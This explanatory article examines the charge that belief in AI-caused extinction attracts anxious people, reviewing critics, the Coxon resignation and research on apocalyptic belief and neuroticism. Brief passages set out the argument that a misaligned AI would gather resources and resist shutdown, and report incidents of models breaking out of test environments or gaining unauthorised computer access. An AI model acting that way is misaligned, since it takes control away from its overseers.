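# Apocalyptic belief about advanced AI and its psychological appeal

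## What is being claimed about people who fear AI catastrophe?

The AI-doom view is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. People who hold this view call the danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many also state a p(doom), their own probability for such a catastrophe. For about a decade, critics have not only argued about the technology but also claimed that the view attracts anxious or unstable people and is an old kind of doomsday faith expressed in technical terms.

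People who fear AI catastrophe argue that human brains are ordinary matter and no known law caps intelligence at the human level, so engineers may come to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, including building better systems. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system's goals match human goals. If they don't match, they argue, the system will pursue its own goals and have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, and people will lose control of what happens next. The system needs no malice to do this. In the stock illustration, which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski retold in his critical talk *Superintelligence* (2016), a machine built to run a paperclip factory exterminates humanity because human blood contains iron. A forum post, *Why AI may not save the world*, also argues that an AI need not be evil or even conscious, and that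 its goals could simply be unrelated to ours.

Such arguments circulated for years among forum writers and philosophers before reaching the evening news in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and explained why on X. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces much of the thread, including its most widely repeated line, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction.

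Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems' goals match what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are at the far end of the range, with a 2025 book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News in *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that the probability of "something bad happening" is very low if developers build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. These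 people differ on the odds, the date and whether anyone can avoid the outcome, so a psychological account that fits one of them may not fit another.

### The charge, as critics make it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, described the public conversation about AI as "shot through with hysterical fear and paranoia". He argued that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, which he defined as a social contagion. He sorted the people who call for regulation into two groups named after the supporters of Prohibition: "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. He suspected that some Baptists exaggerate the danger of their own work to make it sound important, and that others are paid to raise the alarm. He also wrote that "AI risk" has become a cult. He allowed that many cults are harmless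 and may even "serve a purpose for alienated people who find homes in them", but said this one's members had "whipped themselves into a frenzy". He linked it to millenarianism, the expectation of a total and imminent transformation of the world, by quoting Wikipedia's definition of the term with AI inserted in square brackets.

Andreessen also conceded that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he gave two other arguments. He wrote that AI is code, which wants nothing because it is not alive, and that those who predict doom name no test that could prove them wrong. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, doesn't think AI will kill everyone either, but he complained that shouting "you're in a cult" doesn't answer whether it will. He added that Andreessen had only called names, which was a little unfair given those two arguments. Whether they are sound, though,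 does not depend on the believers' state of mind.

Cegłowski had been more careful about this seven years earlier. His talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", sets out the premises of the argument and then disputes them. He argued that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know that it can grow without limit, and that a cleverer being doesn't always get its way, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier. He also pointed out that the AI that worked in 2016 came from training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, and that these networks had no obvious part that a machine could keep rewriting to make itself smarter. He turned only then to what he called the outside view, which means judging a belief by its form and associations. He said that if people in robes come to the door with an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, their robes should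 still count when judging the claim.

Cegłowski thought that, from outside, the belief looked like "Religion 2.0". He said believers imagine building a god instead of obeying one, as earlier believers did, and in this way "even committed atheists can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". He counted four ways a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. The philosopher Émile Torres has since developed the comparison with a secular religion at length. Cegłowski also said that sincere belief leads to grandiosity, megalomania and a habit of seeing oneself as the lone hero of a comic book, though he did not say that believers are anxious. He called many of them "freakishly smart" and wondered whether very smart people are especially prone to this sort of conversion.

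Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk in June of this year. One of the talk's complaints, that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", is now dated. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments or gained unauthorised access to real computers, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Nobody can observe an extinction in advance, but researchers can now study the systems' behaviour in a way they could not in 2016.

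The most clinical version comes from LessWrong, the forum where much of the worry about AI took shape. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* links the appeal of apocalypse stories to a list of diagnoses. It says that seeing AI as a force waiting to betray humanity "closely mirrors" paranoid personality disorder and persecutory delusions, and it likens compulsive reading of AI news to obsessive-compulsive disorder or generalized anxiety disorder. It treats belief in a godlike AI as a possible sign of schizotypal personality disorder or schizophrenia, and a sense of being the prophet who must warn the world as a possible sign of mania. The post contains no survey, case or comparison with people who don't fear AI, so it doesn't test any of these hypotheses. The analogy with paranoia is also weak, because a person with persecutory delusions thinks that someone means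 to harm them, whereas the standard argument about AI concerns a machine that is indifferent to people.

The charge came back in force after Coxon resigned. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, called the view "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" in an interview that Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reports with approval. He traced it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and stressed that its prophecies date from the early 2000s, when there was hardly any AI. Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes" of that factory. President Trump prefers the word "hoax", as Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) notes. A hoax is a deliberate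 deception, so this accusation conflicts with the others, which assume that the fear is sincere. Coxon does seem to be sincere, since he apparently gave up money by leaving. He told Axios that he left after four months, when Anthropic's employees need six for their stock to vest. Sincere people are often wrong, and his critics mostly grant that he means what he says.

### Four claims and a rival explanation

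The critics tend to mix several claims, sometimes within one paragraph, and evidence for one may not support another.

The selection claim is that anxious people are more likely than calm ones to adopt the view. The LessWrong post makes this claim outright, and Andreessen's remark about alienated people who find a home in cults is similar, but concerns loneliness rather than anxiety. The effect claim is that the view makes people anxious, whatever they were like before. Hamiel's "factory" implies this, since a factory makes its product from ordinary materials, and so does Andreessen's talk of frenzy. Cegłowski gave a small example from his own life. As a young man in Vermont, he drove home at night listening to a radio host interview fringe thinkers, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He said that AI scenarios give him the same feeling.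 He did not believe those scenarios, which suggests that people can feel the fear without holding the belief.

The comfort claim is that the view makes people who are already troubled, perhaps by death or a lack of purpose, feel better by giving them a great cause, a community and possibly eternal life. Cegłowski states this most plainly when he refers to the "comforts of faith".

The last claim is the debunking one, that the belief is false, or at least that nobody has good grounds for it, because it comes from anxiety or a religious impulse. Sankar's point about dates is an example. He implies that if people were predicting doom before the technology existed, the technology cannot be what convinced them. The LessWrong post reaches the same conclusion when it calls the fear a "psychological projection". Whether a belief's causes can tell us about its merits is a question of logic, which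 measuring people's moods cannot settle by itself.

A general pessimism about civilization could make people both anxious and ready to believe in an AI catastrophe. Anxiety and the AI-doom view would then occur together although neither caused the other. Critics seldom consider this possibility, though the LessWrong post touches on it by noting that many people who worry about AI also worry about climate change, economic collapse and social decay. Salon suggests, half-seriously, that people's opinions may depend on how deeply they absorbed *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which could be another common cause.

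An invented town of 1,000 residents, half of them pessimists, shows how misleading this can be. Among the 500 pessimists, 40 per cent are anxious and 40 per cent hold the AI-doom view. Among the other 500 residents, 10 per cent are anxious and 10 per cent hold the view. Anxiety and the view are unconnected within each group, so 80 pessimists and 5 of the others are both anxious and hold the view. Across the whole town, 85 of the 250 anxious residents (34 per cent) hold the view, compared with 165 of the 750 calm ones (22 per cent). The difference in pessimism accounts for this entire gap, but a pollster who didn't know about it could mistake the gap for support for the selection claim or the effect claim.

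| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who were anxious before they met the argument accept it more often than calm people who met the same argument | Both groups accept it at the same rate |
| Effect | Anxiety rises after people meet or adopt the view, and does not rise in similar people who haven't | Believers are no more anxious than they were before |
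| Comfort | Distress falls after adoption, and believers feel a loss when the danger seems to recede | Reassuring news brings believers plain relief |
| Third factor | The link between anxiety and belief vanishes among people who are equally pessimistic | The link survives the comparison |
| Debunking | Whatever produced the belief has no connection with its truth, and no independent reasons support it | Independent reasons support it, whoever holds it |

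If a single survey finds that anxious people are more afraid of AI, researchers can't use it to distinguish selection from effect, because it doesn't show whether the anxiety or the fear of AI came first. Both may occur. The LessWrong post describes a loop in which fearful people seek out AI news and the news makes them more fearful. Selection is also compatible with comfort, and we would expect it if comfort draws anxious people to the view. Effect and comfort can coexist too, since a person could gain a sense of purpose from the view and lose sleep over it, so researchers have to specify which distress they measured.

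Therapists' reports have the same problem. Jenny and Justin Matthews, who treat anxiety, told CBS News that more of their clients now feel anxious about AI. AI may be making calm people anxious, or people who would have come to therapy anyway may have found a new subject to worry about. They may not be worried about extinction, either. Justin Matthews attributed much of the anxiety to the job market, and the students CBS interviewed talked about privacy and society's reliance on AI. The same broadcast cited a survey in which the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2026. That is a large change, but someone can be more concerned than excited about AI without thinking about human extinction.

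### What "anxious" can mean

The charge also leans on the word "anxious", which covers at least four conditions.

Ordinary worry is fear of a definite danger. It rises and falls with how great the danger looks, and it helps people stay alive. Neuroticism, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, is the tendency to feel negative emotions easily and often. Everybody falls somewhere on the scale, and a high score is not an illness. An anxiety disorder is an illness, with diagnostic criteria. In generalized anxiety disorder, for instance, a person worries excessively about many things on most days for at least six months, finds the worry hard to control, has symptoms such as muscle tension or broken sleep, and suffers or functions badly as a result. Existential anxiety is distress about death, meaninglessness and lack of control as conditions of life, rather than about a definite danger. Despite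 the similar name, it is distinct from belief in existential risk, and a person can have either without the other. Someone may, for example, put the probability of AI catastrophe at 50 per cent and feel no existential anxiety.

Therapists distinguish worry from disorder more by how it affects the person's life than by its topic. Jenny Matthews called concern about AI reasonable and said the question is when it starts "consuming day-to-day". CBS also used the term anticipatory anxiety, meaning worry about something that hasn't happened yet. That description fits every fear of a future AI catastrophe, so it can't distinguish well-founded fears from unfounded ones.

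A hypothetical accountant, Marta, reads Coxon's thread, decides that AI has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2040, and has slept badly ever since. Those facts could fit any of the four headings, but her reaction to a research result that convinced her AI was safe would help distinguish between them. If hers was an ordinary worry, she would sleep well again. If she is high in neuroticism, she would sleep well for a few nights and then start worrying about her mortgage, as she worried about her exams at eighteen. If she has an anxiety disorder, the worry would probably move to other things and keep disrupting her work, and she would need treatment whatever the researchers had found. If the trouble was existential anxiety, the result would barely help, since she would still die one day and still not know what her life is for.

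In real people, these cases can overlap. High neuroticism makes an anxiety disorder more likely, and a person with a disorder can be worrying about a real danger. But a pollster who asked Marta only whether AI made her anxious would hear the same "yes" and the same 15 per cent in all four cases.

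## Why might belief in a coming catastrophe appeal to people?

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least five reasons why a prediction of catastrophe might attract or convince people. Most of their work concerns religious prophecy or the end of the world in general, and very little concerns AI. It is still relevant to the charge against the AI-doom view, because some of the proposals imply that believers are frightened, while others imply that they used to be frightened and have found relief.

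### Danger and uncertainty

Threat sensitivity is the simplest proposal. Anxious people tend to notice signs of danger early and to rate bad outcomes as likely, so an argument that ends in disaster will seem more plausible to them than to calm people. They needn't benefit from the belief, as long as it seems true to them. Some jumpiness may be useful, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. *Between moral judgment and randomness* (Bandaranayake, 2026), a theoretical paper about how people explain suffering, describes a version of this idea from the cognitive science of religion. People tend to see an agent behind uncertain events, perhaps because it was safer to mistake a noise for a predator than to miss a real one.

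If threat sensitivity explains belief in AI doom, believers should have been anxious before they encountered the argument, and should still be anxious now. They should also worry about pandemics, war and their own health, because threat sensitivity isn't specific to AI. James Good (2026), in *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism (Imminent & Prepping Beliefs)*, tested a related idea. He tried to get some people to focus on preventing losses and others on pursuing gains, and also varied how abstractly they were thinking. Neither change significantly affected belief in an imminent end or in the need to prepare for one. This is weak evidence against threat sensitivity, since a few minutes of an online survey can hardly reproduce a lifelong temperament.

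Intolerance of uncertainty is the tendency to find not knowing hard to bear, regardless of how bad the possible outcomes are. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may feel some relief when it arrives, even if the news is bad. Similarly, expecting a definite catastrophe might be easier to live with than not knowing what will happen. Bandaranayake proposes a related "Randomness Intolerance Hypothesis", which holds that people have little tolerance for seeing the major events of their lives as random, so they build explanations that give those events a moral or cosmic order. The paper illustrates the hypothesis with clinical cases but does not test it.

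People who can't tolerate uncertainty should be drawn to firm predictions, especially ones with a date, and equally to firm assurances that nothing will happen, but not to positions in between. Many people who fear AI don't fit this pattern well. Hubinger's figure of over 10 per cent leaves the outcome uncertain, and it adds uncertainty for anyone who had assumed that life would go on as before. The usual AI story also lacks the moral order that Bandaranayake thinks people are looking for, since the machine kills good and bad people alike. Even an explanation that supplies order can make fear worse. Bandaranayake's example is religious scrupulosity, a condition often classed with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people confess compulsively and never feel forgiven.

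### Fear of death

According to terror management theory, the knowledge that they will die would overwhelm people if they had no defence against it. Their defence is a shared worldview that lets them feel they will in some way survive. They may expect literal immortality, through a soul or an afterlife, or symbolic immortality, through children, works or a cause that outlasts them. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012) argue that religions have appealed to people so persistently in large part because they promise literal immortality.

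Jong, Ross and colleagues explain in *The religious correlates of death anxiety* that the theory predicts the least fear of death among the very religious and the irreligious, and the most among people who are unsure. If belief in AI doom works like a religion, its firmest believers and firmest opponents should both be calm, while people who are unsure should be anxious.

Cegłowski's remark about the comforts of faith fits this theory, at least for people who expect a superintelligence to make them immortal. The expectation of extinction fits it much less well, because extinction would leave no one to remember the dead or carry on their work. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies in which Uri Lifshin and colleagues gave people a scientific article predicting the end of the world. People who believed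 in an immortal soul accepted the article more readily than nonbelievers did, although both groups were about equally willing to accept an unrelated scientific article. Soul believers became less willing to accept the prediction when the researchers first prompted them to think about symbolic immortality. The pattern held when the article put the end 50 to 200 years away, which made concern for living relatives an unlikely explanation.

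Many people in the AI debate are secular, and according to terror management theory they should resist the idea of extinction. They could still gain symbolic immortality by helping to prevent it, but only if they think prevention is possible. The theory therefore better explains why a person might join a campaign against a 30 per cent risk of extinction than why anyone would believe that doom is certain.

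In *Death and end times* (2018), Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance tested whether thoughts of death make people believe in the apocalypse. They measured participants' religious fundamentalism, reminded some of them of death, and then asked about end-times beliefs drawn from religious prophecy. The reminder strengthened those beliefs in people high in fundamentalism and weakened them in people low in it. Fear of death therefore seems to have pushed people further towards what they already thought. If this carries over to AI, a reminder of death would make committed believers in a catastrophe more certain and sceptics more dismissive, but it would not explain how anyone came to believe in one.

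It is also unclear how far to trust experiments of this kind. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt by 21 American laboratories to repeat a well-known 1994 terror management experiment. In the original, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that the team had developed with several of the original authors, and the rest designed their own from the published description. Across more than 2,200 participants, neither group of laboratories found the effect. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect or a very small one.

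The theory's defenders had two objections. One of the original authors had said that they would not run the study around the election of Donald Trump, when the laboratories were collecting data, because the election might have disturbed Americans' feelings about their country. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, a founder of the theory, argued that the team had ignored its own plan, which by their reading required at least 40 people per condition in each laboratory. When they dropped the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. They used Bayesian methods, which can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence. Most of their analyses counted against the effect, which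 suggests that the objectors' result depended on the rules they chose.

Other replication attempts have had similar results. Two experiments in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online, did not reproduce the effect of death reminders on patriotism. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled a series of their own failed replications and found an average effect that did not differ significantly from zero. By contrast, Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries and replicated the narrower finding that researchers can bring thoughts of death to mind. The theory requires this step, but the result doesn't show that people then defend their worldview.

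*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest assessment, covering between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. It concludes that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher and calls the review a possible "nail in the coffin" for the theory. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to plan for a correlation of only 0.18, or a difference of a little under 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. An experiment needs about 235 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. An experiment such as Routledge's usually needs more, because it has to show that the reminder affects two kinds of people differently. His result is plausible, but critics of the AI-doom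 view can't safely rely on it until someone repeats it in a large study.

### Meaning and importance

A person who thinks that history is in its last decade, and that few others have noticed, has an urgent purpose and an important part to play. Cegłowski made this point when he described believers who see themselves as the lone hero of a comic book. If this explains the appeal, people who lack a sense of purpose should be the most willing to believe, and they should find life more meaningful once they do.

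Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge (2019), in *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, tested the first half of this on students. In one experiment, with 141 students, they threatened some participants' sense of meaning and bolstered that of others. The threat increased belief in a coming apocalypse, but only among students who had said beforehand that their lives had little meaning. In another experiment, with 206 students, the researchers expected a threat to meaning to make cynical people keener on preparing for the collapse of society. It had no significant effect on cynical students and made less cynical ones less keen. The researchers counted both experiments as support for their idea, which overstates the support from the second. Their measure of beliefs about preparing was also poor, since answers to its four questions agreed only loosely.

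In *An existential function of doomsday*, Samuel Kaslon then ran an experiment with 202 people recruited online. Some read an article with evidence that the end of the world was near, and the rest read one about the end of bookstores. He expected the first article to make life feel more meaningful for people who were cynical or in a crisis of meaning, but it did not. Together these experiments are tentative evidence that a lack of meaning makes people readier to believe in the end, but they provide no evidence that the belief supplies meaning. However, a single article is limited exposure to the belief, and it can't give a reader the colleagues, daily work and sense of mission that someone might find by joining the AI safety community (the researchers, organisations and forums concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI).

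### Enjoyment without belief

Some people may like stories about the end of the world. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that they can become so absorbed in such a story that they say they believe it when they don't. He compares them to people who slip into make-believe while watching *Ancient Aliens*, a television series about visitors from space.

Levy looks for two signs that a belief is not sincere: people accept transparently weak evidence for it, which suggests that they don't much care whether it is true, and they don't act on it. In an Ipsos poll of May 2012, about one person in seven worldwide reported believing that the end was near, and 8 per cent named that December, when the Mayan calendar resets. Yet few seem to have lost sleep over it, and even fewer took out large loans expecting never to repay them. Levy contrasts them with climate scientists,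 who hold their evidence to a high standard, feel anxious about the future and sometimes decide against having children. He suspects that some people who talk about p(doom) are only enjoying themselves, but thinks it is probably too soon to judge the experts.

His test of behaviour needs care when people state a probability. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in the next ten years should still save for retirement, because she thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving that risk. People also neglect dangers they sincerely believe in, as most smokers do. Giving something up for a belief is better evidence of holding it than failing to act is of not holding it, so Coxon's decision to leave before his stock vested is stronger evidence of his sincerity than an ordinary life would be of someone else's insincerity. If part of the audience for AI doom follows it for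 enjoyment, those people should be neither very distressed nor much comforted.

### Distressed believers and relieved ones

These proposals conflict most in their predictions about how believers feel. If the threat sensitivity explanation is right, believers should be more distressed than other people, because the belief adds to the fears they already had. If the belief comforts them by making the future seem certain, easing the fear of death or giving them a purpose, they should be calmer than they were before.

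Suppose the average adult scores 4 on a ten-point scale of distress, and people who will later adopt the AI-doom view score 6. A year after adopting it, they might score 7 if the threat-sensitivity explanation is right, or 4 if the comfort proposal is right. In the second case, a researcher who surveyed them only after that year would find no difference between believers and the average adult, and could wrongly conclude that the view had never attracted anxious people.

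The charge that apocalyptic belief about AI attracts anxious people is compatible with believers being either calm or distressed. How believers feel therefore can't refute the charge unless the critic says in advance which psychological mechanism is at work. Different mechanisms may also apply to different people, or to the same person at different times.

### The Billet study

The most detailed research on this kind of belief is by Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. Its 25 items measure five dimensions of belief. They then gave it to 1,409 Americans in a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The sample included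 Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

After completing the scale, each participant read about one randomly assigned category of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the options included spending 10 per cent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

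Most of the results for each dimension come from *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) and the UC Irvine release *Apocalypse now*.

| Dimension | What it measures | How people with high scores responded to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Rated it as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
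| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause the end | Rated it as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause the end | Gave less support to extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence the respondent has over the end | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be a good thing (high) or a bad one (low) | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

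The result in the last row puzzled the researchers, since someone who looks forward to the end might be expected to let it happen. They found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained the result.

Nearly a third of the participants believed the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a transformation that leads to utopia, so the share of Americans who expect human extinction may be smaller. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies cites a 2022 survey in which 39 per cent of respondents said humanity is "living in the end times", whereas Pew Research Center found that only 10 per cent of American adults think Jesus will definitely or probably return in their lifetime.

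Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on the belief that the end of the world would have a divine cause, and they were more inclined to see the end as good. Nonreligious people thought the end was further off than the religious groups did and expected nothing good from it, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause it. In most groups, younger people held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people.

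The team also controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism and other traits, and beliefs about the end still predicted how people responded to the risks. According to StudyFinds, those beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in perceived severity and 16 per cent of the variation in tolerance. So a general tendency to worry cannot be the whole reason why people who expect the end take global risks seriously. The selection claim, however, depends on whether neurotic people are more likely to expect the end in the first place. The control doesn't show this, and surveys about neuroticism and attitudes to AI address it more directly.

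The study provides less evidence about AI than its headlines suggest. Participants were split among five categories of risk, so only about 280 would have read about technological risk, which included disinformation as well as AI. The study randomly assigned the category of risk but not people's beliefs, so it can't show that expecting the end causes people to see risks as severe. Alarming news about AI or the climate may instead make them think that the end is near. Every measure of extreme action was also an answer on a questionnaire, which requires no commitment, so Levy's inattentive believers in the Mayan prophecy might have given the same answers.

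Billet thinks that end-of-world beliefs can comfort people. He told DW that those who expect a utopia afterwards, and think they have a personal role to play, can tolerate threats that distress others. "There's evidence that these beliefs help us cope with an uncertain world," he said. In the same interview, he said that people who expect the end in their lifetime fear global risks more than others do. The two statements are compatible because fear is linked to expecting the end soon, as threat sensitivity predicts, while tolerance is linked to hope and a sense of control, as the comfort proposal predicts.

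Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon would score high on perceived closeness and human causation, and would not expect a utopia to follow. Based on these results, that person should be more alarmed than most people and more willing to support drastic action. A sense of personal control might reduce the alarm of people who work to prevent the catastrophe. They have less reason for hope, because the good future that many people in the AI debate imagine depends on avoiding the catastrophe.

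Even for believers who expect a utopia, a correlation can't show that the belief helped them. People who already cope well with threats may be drawn to hopeful versions of the apocalypse. Trust in God could also produce both the hope and the tolerance, even if the prophecy had no effect. And a person who says she could tolerate the harm from a pandemic may still lie awake worrying about it. To test Billet's suggestion, researchers would also need to know how distressed people were before they adopted the belief. Kaslon randomly assigned some people to read that the end was near, but he measured meaning in life, and he found no benefit for the people he thought would gain most.

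## Are anxious members of the public more afraid of AI catastrophe?

On the evidence so far, anxious people are probably a little more afraid of AI catastrophe. In surveys from several countries, people high in neuroticism view AI slightly less favourably than calmer people. But most of these surveys measured how much people like or dislike AI, and someone can dislike it because it may take her job or leak her medical records, without thinking about extinction. The few that included a statement about the end of humanity mostly averaged the answers with answers about other things. The Billet study measured end-of-the-world beliefs and controlled for neuroticism, but it wasn't about AI in particular.

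### Neuroticism and dislike of AI

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. They randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the questions, while the rest answered straight away. Most participants disagreed with the statements about doom and leaned towards optimism. More neurotic and lonelier people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, and people who were agreeable, socially confident or at ease with technology had more favourable ones. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. The loneliness result fits Andreessen's remark about alienated people, though lonely people may be gloomier about most things.

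The statements were a rough measure of belief in catastrophe. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, quotes two of them: "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". The first is about dislike. The second comes closer to the AI-doom view, but an AI could take over without killing anyone, and both statements measure worry rather than how likely people think the outcome is. Neuroticism questionnaires also ask people how much they worry. Someone who worries about everything will tend to agree with any sentence that begins "I worry that", so part of the link with neuroticism may come from the wording. The personality questionnaire was also very short, with ten items for five traits.

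In a 2022 study of people in Germany and China, Sindermann and colleagues found that neuroticism was the only Big Five trait associated with negative attitudes to AI in both countries, and the effects were small. Their five-statement questionnaire mentions extinction. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), which surveyed researchers, lists statements with the same content. Respondents say whether they fear AI, whether they trust it, and whether they expect it to destroy humankind, to benefit humankind, and to cause many job losses.

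The score for negative attitudes averages the answers to questions about fear, destruction and jobs. On a five-point scale, a person who is certain that AI will eliminate jobs (5), is afraid of AI (4) and strongly disagrees that it will destroy humankind (1) scores 3.3. So does a person who is neutral about jobs (3), neutral about fear (3) and agrees that AI will destroy humankind (4). A researcher who looks only at the average can't distinguish belief that AI will destroy humankind from worry about jobs.

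Later research with the same statements examined the answers to each one separately. Among 351 English speakers who took a personality test on a website, a general tendency to sadness explained 3.7 per cent of the variation in negative attitudes, a correlation of about 0.19. Tendencies to fear and anger had weaker links. Of the three negative statements, the one about destroying humankind had the strongest link with sadness. These volunteers don't represent any country, and their answers to the three statements agreed only loosely. Still, the result is some evidence that unhappy people are more inclined to believe in extinction by AI, as well as to dislike AI. The theory behind the personality test treats sadness as a reaction to separation from other people, so the finding fits the loneliness result better than the idea that believers are anxious.

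Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, predicted that neurotic people would be more negative about AI. Earlier researchers had found that neurotic people felt more unease after meeting a lifelike robot. The team gave 298 Americans a 44-item Big Five personality questionnaire and 12 statements measuring general approval or disapproval of AI. Agreeableness and younger age predicted more favourable attitudes, and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories predicted less favourable ones. The abstract does not list neuroticism as a predictor.

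A sample of 298 gives about a 94 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, but only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.1. The study is therefore decent evidence against a correlation of 0.2 but poor evidence against a smaller one. *Attitudes towards AI* also describes a plan to analyse eleven predictors together, so the analysis may have attributed some of neuroticism's effect to traits that overlap with it.

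Two studies of medical students in China did find a link between neuroticism and wariness of AI. In *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, more neurotic students took a more reserved view of AI. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, more neurotic students were slightly more concerned about data privacy and security. Neither finding is about extinction. Worrying about the privacy of patients' records is an ordinary response to a definite danger, and future doctors probably should worry about it somewhat.

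*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject by asking whether ChatGPT is a danger to humanity. Among 472 people in Serbia, those with negative attitudes to AI in general were more likely to see ChatGPT as an existential threat. The personality questionnaire included emotionality, a trait similar to neuroticism, but the abstract emphasises political outlook instead. Favouring authority and hierarchy was associated with more negative attitudes among men but more positive ones among women. Even this study is an awkward test of the AI-doom view, because many people who hold it, including Coxon, don't think current models could kill everyone.

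Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Average fear was 3.38 on a five-point scale, a little above the midpoint. People who feared the singularity more had less favourable attitudes to AI, with a correlation of −0.30. The study did not measure general anxiety or personality, so it can't show whether anxious people are more afraid. A person could also agree with one of its items, "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality", while being sure that the singularity will never happen. The participants' average attitude to AI was more favourable than neutral, so many of them seem to have liked existing AI despite fearing the singularity.

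### Other explanations for who worries

People's outlook may matter more than their temperament. *Conditional Values* (2026) compared many countries and found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicted people's views of AI more consistently than anything else in its data. But removing that belief from the statistical model worsened its predictions by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect sorting).

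Faith in science could be a third factor like the one that misled the pollster in the invented town of 1,000 residents. Someone who doubts that new technology makes life better may be both more anxious about the future and more willing to believe that AI will end badly. To check this, researchers would have to ask the same people about their neuroticism, their optimism about science and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

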